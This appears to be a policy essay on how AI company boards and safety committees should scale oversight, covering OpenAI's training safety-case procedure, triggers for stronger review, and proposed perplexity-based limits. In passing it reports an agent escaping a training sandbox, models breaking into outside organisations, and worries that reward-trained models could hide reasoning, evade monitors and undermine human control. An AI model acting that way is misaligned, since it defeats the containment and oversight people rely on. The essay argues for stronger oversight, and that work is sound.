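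| Several research programmes | A risk team that doesn't report to the heads of research | Mostly a proposal; OpenAI has a lead for each type of risk and a head of safety |
| Several research programmes | Internal audit | Promised by six companies for 31 December |
| Listed company | A board safety committee | Practice at OpenAI, which isn't yet listed, and at Anthropic; promised elsewhere |
| Listed company | Staff and advisers who work only for that committee | A proposal |

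In a laboratory of 20 people, the main danger is that the founder decides everything and nobody has clear permission to say no. Lack of information is a smaller problem, because everyone may know about every large experiment. One person other than the founder should be able to stop a run, and the board should know if the founder dismisses that person.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are still behind the most capable ones. Developers who use it start with cheap preliminary tests and add stronger measures once a model passes set thresholds. A small laboratory could also afford a modest audit. Gomez and colleagues judge that auditing who makes decisions, and with what information, costs the least and causes the least friction, while auditing the models themselves costs the most.

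Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, shows how little a small frontier lab may disclose. Its founders presented freedom from management overhead and product cycles as an advantage. It wasn't among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI scored in 2025. It appears to have published no framework and no account of who can stop a training run, so outsiders can't judge whether its controls are good.

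The founders also planned to release nothing before they had built a safe superintelligence. A company with no product has no system cards to publish, and without $500 million in revenue it avoids most of SB 53's duties. Safe Superintelligence could fix much of this by publishing one page that names the person who can stop a run, the people who can dismiss that person, and the tests the company uses. Publishing a framework isn't enough by itself. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, published one, and SaferAI gave it 10% for governance.

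Once a company has several research programmes, nobody sees all the risks in the course of their ordinary work, so someone has to be responsible for assessing them together. A separate risk team can do this and examine how programmes interact, for instance when one group's hacking model gets access to another group's automated research tools. Internal audit also becomes worthwhile at this stage, because there are now enough procedures for some to fail unnoticed. Gomez and colleagues suggest building up internal audit gradually as the models become more capable.

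A stock market listing adds shareholders who can sell their shares, quarterly reporting, and legal liability for what the company tells investors. Anthropic's prospectus describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure", which protects its directors from shareholders fairly well but doesn't give them more time for oversight. In October, the company's safety and risk committee had two members, one of whom runs a large drug company.

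A board safety committee needs a few staff of its own who can read test results, interview researchers and hire a specialist without asking management. No frontier AI company is publicly known to provide such staff. Paul Christiano's appointment gave OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an expert, but an expert member is still a part-time director with a full agenda.

Companies should time these stages by what their models can do as well as by size. A 30-person laboratory that trains a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra needs auditors immediately, while a 3,000-person company that mostly sells software built on older models could wait.

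### What a committee can review itself

A board safety committee might need ten hours to review a risky project properly, including reading, questions and a meeting. If a company grows from eight such projects a year to 60, the time needed rises from 80 hours to 600, which is far more than part-time directors can give.

If the committee had 120 hours, it could review the six riskiest projects itself, delegate the other 54 to the company's risk team, and then check five of those at random.

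| Work | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest projects, reviewed by the committee | 6 | 60 |
| Random sample of the delegated reviews | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 11 | 110 |
| Left over | | 10 |

The committee stays within its budget, but it could miss a lot. If one of the 54 delegated reviews contains a serious mistake, the committee has a 5 in 54 chance, or about 9%, of sampling that review. If three contain serious mistakes, the committee has about a 26% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 90%, it would have to check 29 reviews, which would take 290 hours.

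A sample of five is therefore a poor way to catch a particular mistake. But it shows the committee roughly how good the risk team's work is, and the team will be more careful if any review might be picked. When the committee finds a serious mistake in one of the five, it should assume there are others and have someone recheck the remaining 49.

The choice of the six riskiest projects matters even more. If managers make that choice, they can keep a project away from directors by ranking it seventh. They could also make an honest mistake, since a model may first learn to hide its reasoning in a small experiment. The committee's own staff should check the ranking, and the committee should review any project on which a reviewer dissents, whatever its rank.

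Some dangers span several projects. All 54 delegated projects might depend on the same monitoring system, so one flaw would affect them all, even if reviewers had correctly rated each project as low risk on its own. The committee could use its ten spare hours to look for such shared dependencies. That allows about 11 minutes for each delegated project, enough to read a one-page summary of the safeguards it shares with others.

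Delegation also doesn't remove any work. The risk team still has to spend 540 hours on the 54 reviews, about a third of one employee's year. That is a very small cost for a company that spends billions on training. The directors' lack of time is a weak excuse for leaving projects unreviewed, because they can insist on staff who have the time.

### Safety documents before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and published guidelines for making a safety case during training. It thinks companies should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings surprises that make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear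 power.

Safety cases usually concern a finished system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to the deployment of a system in a particular setting. During training, the system keeps changing, and nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do next month. A safety case made during training therefore has to depend less on the model's good behaviour and more on whether staff could contain the model and notice if it behaved badly.

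A committee that reviews models only when they are about to be released has no chance to stop incidents during training and testing. In July, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The governance framework that OpenAI published in May also mainly covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

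卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the September guidelines, describes the procedure in detail.

1. The training team writes the case. It covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox and surrounding systems contain the model, and how staff monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
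3. Senior leaders review both. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during the run, training pauses automatically. If staff discover something that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, they start a plan to pause every affected run.
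5. After a serious incident, staff investigate the cause, tell any outsiders it affected as soon as possible, and publish their findings.

The senior person in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance review. Staff also have to keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did.

The vetoes are a real change from how OpenAI handles releases, where its Safety Advisory Group can only advise and leadership may decide without it. With a veto, one doubtful reviewer can stop a training run, so the people who want to continue have to convince every reviewer. The dissent report is just as valuable because it assigns one person to disagree, and people find it much easier to disagree when assigned to than when they have to volunteer.

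All the reviewers named in 卜's account are employees the chief executive can replace, and the head of research may want the run to continue. The SSC can read the case, and auditors must get enough access to check it, but the procedure doesn't seem to require the SSC's approval. OpenAI should at least send the SSC the dissent report before a run continues, while directors could still ask for a delay.

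The guidelines also depend on employees feeling free to criticise. That same autumn, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff were now guessing "where the line is". An employee who fears dismissal will probably tone down their criticism in a dissent report.

OpenAI said it was putting the guidelines into effect and expected them to change, so they describe both current practice and plans. It doesn't appear to have published a completed case. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped its safeguards by stage: sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment. A board committee could organise its agenda by the same three stages and ask which models are at each one.

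### What should trigger stronger oversight?

A company needs to decide in advance what will trigger stronger oversight, because managers usually put off adding scrutiny. There are five obvious possible triggers.

| Trigger | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Easy to count | Misses the work AI does |
| Revenue | Accountants already check it | Misses laboratories with nothing to sell |
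| Computing power | Known before training starts | Misses gains from better methods |
| Capability | Closest to the actual danger | Needs good tests, and a model to run them on |
| Research speed | Can give early warning | Very hard to measure |

Staff numbers and revenue are best used to decide what oversight a company can afford, such as a full-time head of audit. They are poor measures of danger, because Safe Superintelligence could build an extremely capable model with few employees and no revenue.

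Computing power has been used as a trigger for longer. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*. "Effective" compute counts improvements in method as well as extra hardware. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's wider spacing between tests at the time. It pointed out that one important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous change could plausibly happen within a threefold increase.

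A rule based on hardware alone would now require testing too rarely. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it doubles every five or six months, so a company that tested at each doubling would test only about twice a year while releasing major models more often. Still, Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, so a hardware rule would be a good minimum that outsiders can check.

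Companies already tighten oversight as models become more capable. Since August, OpenAI has required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as the model Sol. When it determined that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, the company's governance bodies would review the response plan for a model that reached an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

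Capability is getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reached this conclusion about the abilities most relevant to automating AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). A company whose tests no longer distinguish between its last two models should treat the trigger as met, since otherwise worse tests would lead to weaker oversight.

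The faster research moves, the more can change between two board meetings. If research speed doubles, a quarterly review has to cover what used to be six months of change, and the board would need to meet about every six or seven weeks to keep up. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, the industry could see more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At that pace, a quarterly meeting would cover almost five years of progress. Christiano is extremely uncertain about when this might happen, but notes that OpenAI has predicted it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months.

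No single trigger is good enough, so a company should use several and let any one of them start the stronger procedure. It can use planned computing power to decide whether to review a training run before it begins, test results to decide whether to tighten safeguards during the run, and the speed of research to decide how often directors meet.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's objections

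In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that competing AI companies agree on shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

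A language model predicts text one fragment at a time, giving each possible next fragment a probability. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then average the results over a long text. This average is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss if the logarithm is natural. A lower loss or perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

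OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing each fragment of code from 2.7 equally likely options. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

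Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other AI techniques mainly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text. If so, one number could track the most important part of progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, accepting that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and they wanted companies to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they didn't suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

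Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises these objections and the figures below in Japanese.

Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything the model learns afterwards. Anthropic compared OpenAI's losses with its own index of general capability.

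| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's own capability index. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's models, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

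Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. For example, a company that measured its loss on code could train on less code, which would raise its loss and make the limit seem further away than it was. His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. Christiano's concerns support this. He thinks training agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

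Each company measures loss on its own code, so a score of 0.80 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to 0.80 at Anthropic. Only the rates of improvement can be compared. An independent evaluator could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret collection of text, though it would need access to the models before the later stages of training.

These objections rule out loss as the only limit, but it could still be one of several, and Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Loss is useful because researchers can measure it early and use it to forecast how strong a model will be. Anthropic prefers a combination of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring is closest to what a safety committee needs to know, because if a model can evade its monitors, most other evidence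 about it is unreliable.

Anthropic also proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays included such evaluators. Without them, each company would do its own measurements and announce whether it had crossed the line it set for itself.

Boards can act before there is an agreement. The SSC could ask OpenAI to set an internal limit now. For instance, the company could commit not to start a larger training run until its monitors catch a stated share of the harmful behaviour that testers plant. Competitors might not follow, but the directors would have a rule to hold management to.

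### What delay costs, and what it prevents

Every additional review takes time from people who are in short supply. OpenAI says its stricter security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Gomez and colleagues warn that more frequent audits also interrupt safety teams. A researcher who spends two days a week on paperwork has less time to watch for unusual model behavior.

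Some of this cost can easily be compared with the benefit. Suppose a review delays a launch by two days, each day costs $10 million, and the worst accident would cause $50 billion of damage. Reviewing the six riskiest launches costs $120 million a year, which is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of the accident by at least 0.24 percentage points. Reviewing the other 54 launches as thoroughly would cost another $1.08 billion and would have to cut the chance by a further 2.16 points, which is much less likely because those launches are safer. So as the company grows, it should review a few projects thoroughly and the rest quickly, with random checks that the quick reviews are done properly.

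This calculation gives equal weight to the company's losses and the public's, but the company bears the losses from delay, while strangers might suffer most of the harm from an accident. Executives will therefore tend to see reviews as less worthwhile than they are for society as a whole. That is a reason for people outside management to decide how much delay is acceptable.

OpenAI's record suggests that too little delay has so far been a larger error than too much. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the *New York Times* report on the two employees whose warnings executives set aside. It also reports that independent researchers found several security flaws at the company and that OpenAI at first dismissed their findings. Robinson, who saw the process from inside, thinks companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant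 and that OpenAI moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care.

These examples are all cases that went wrong, and nobody has counted the useful launches that needless reviews delayed. But a company can usually recover from a late launch, as OpenAI did when it released Astra soon after its August pause. The organisations that OpenAI's models broke into had no say in the schedule.

Bureaucracy is a better objection to particular procedures than to oversight in general. A committee can limit it by asking once a year which reviews changed a decision, and dropping those that duplicate another check. It should be slower to drop a check that has never found a problem, and someone should first test whether that check would detect one.
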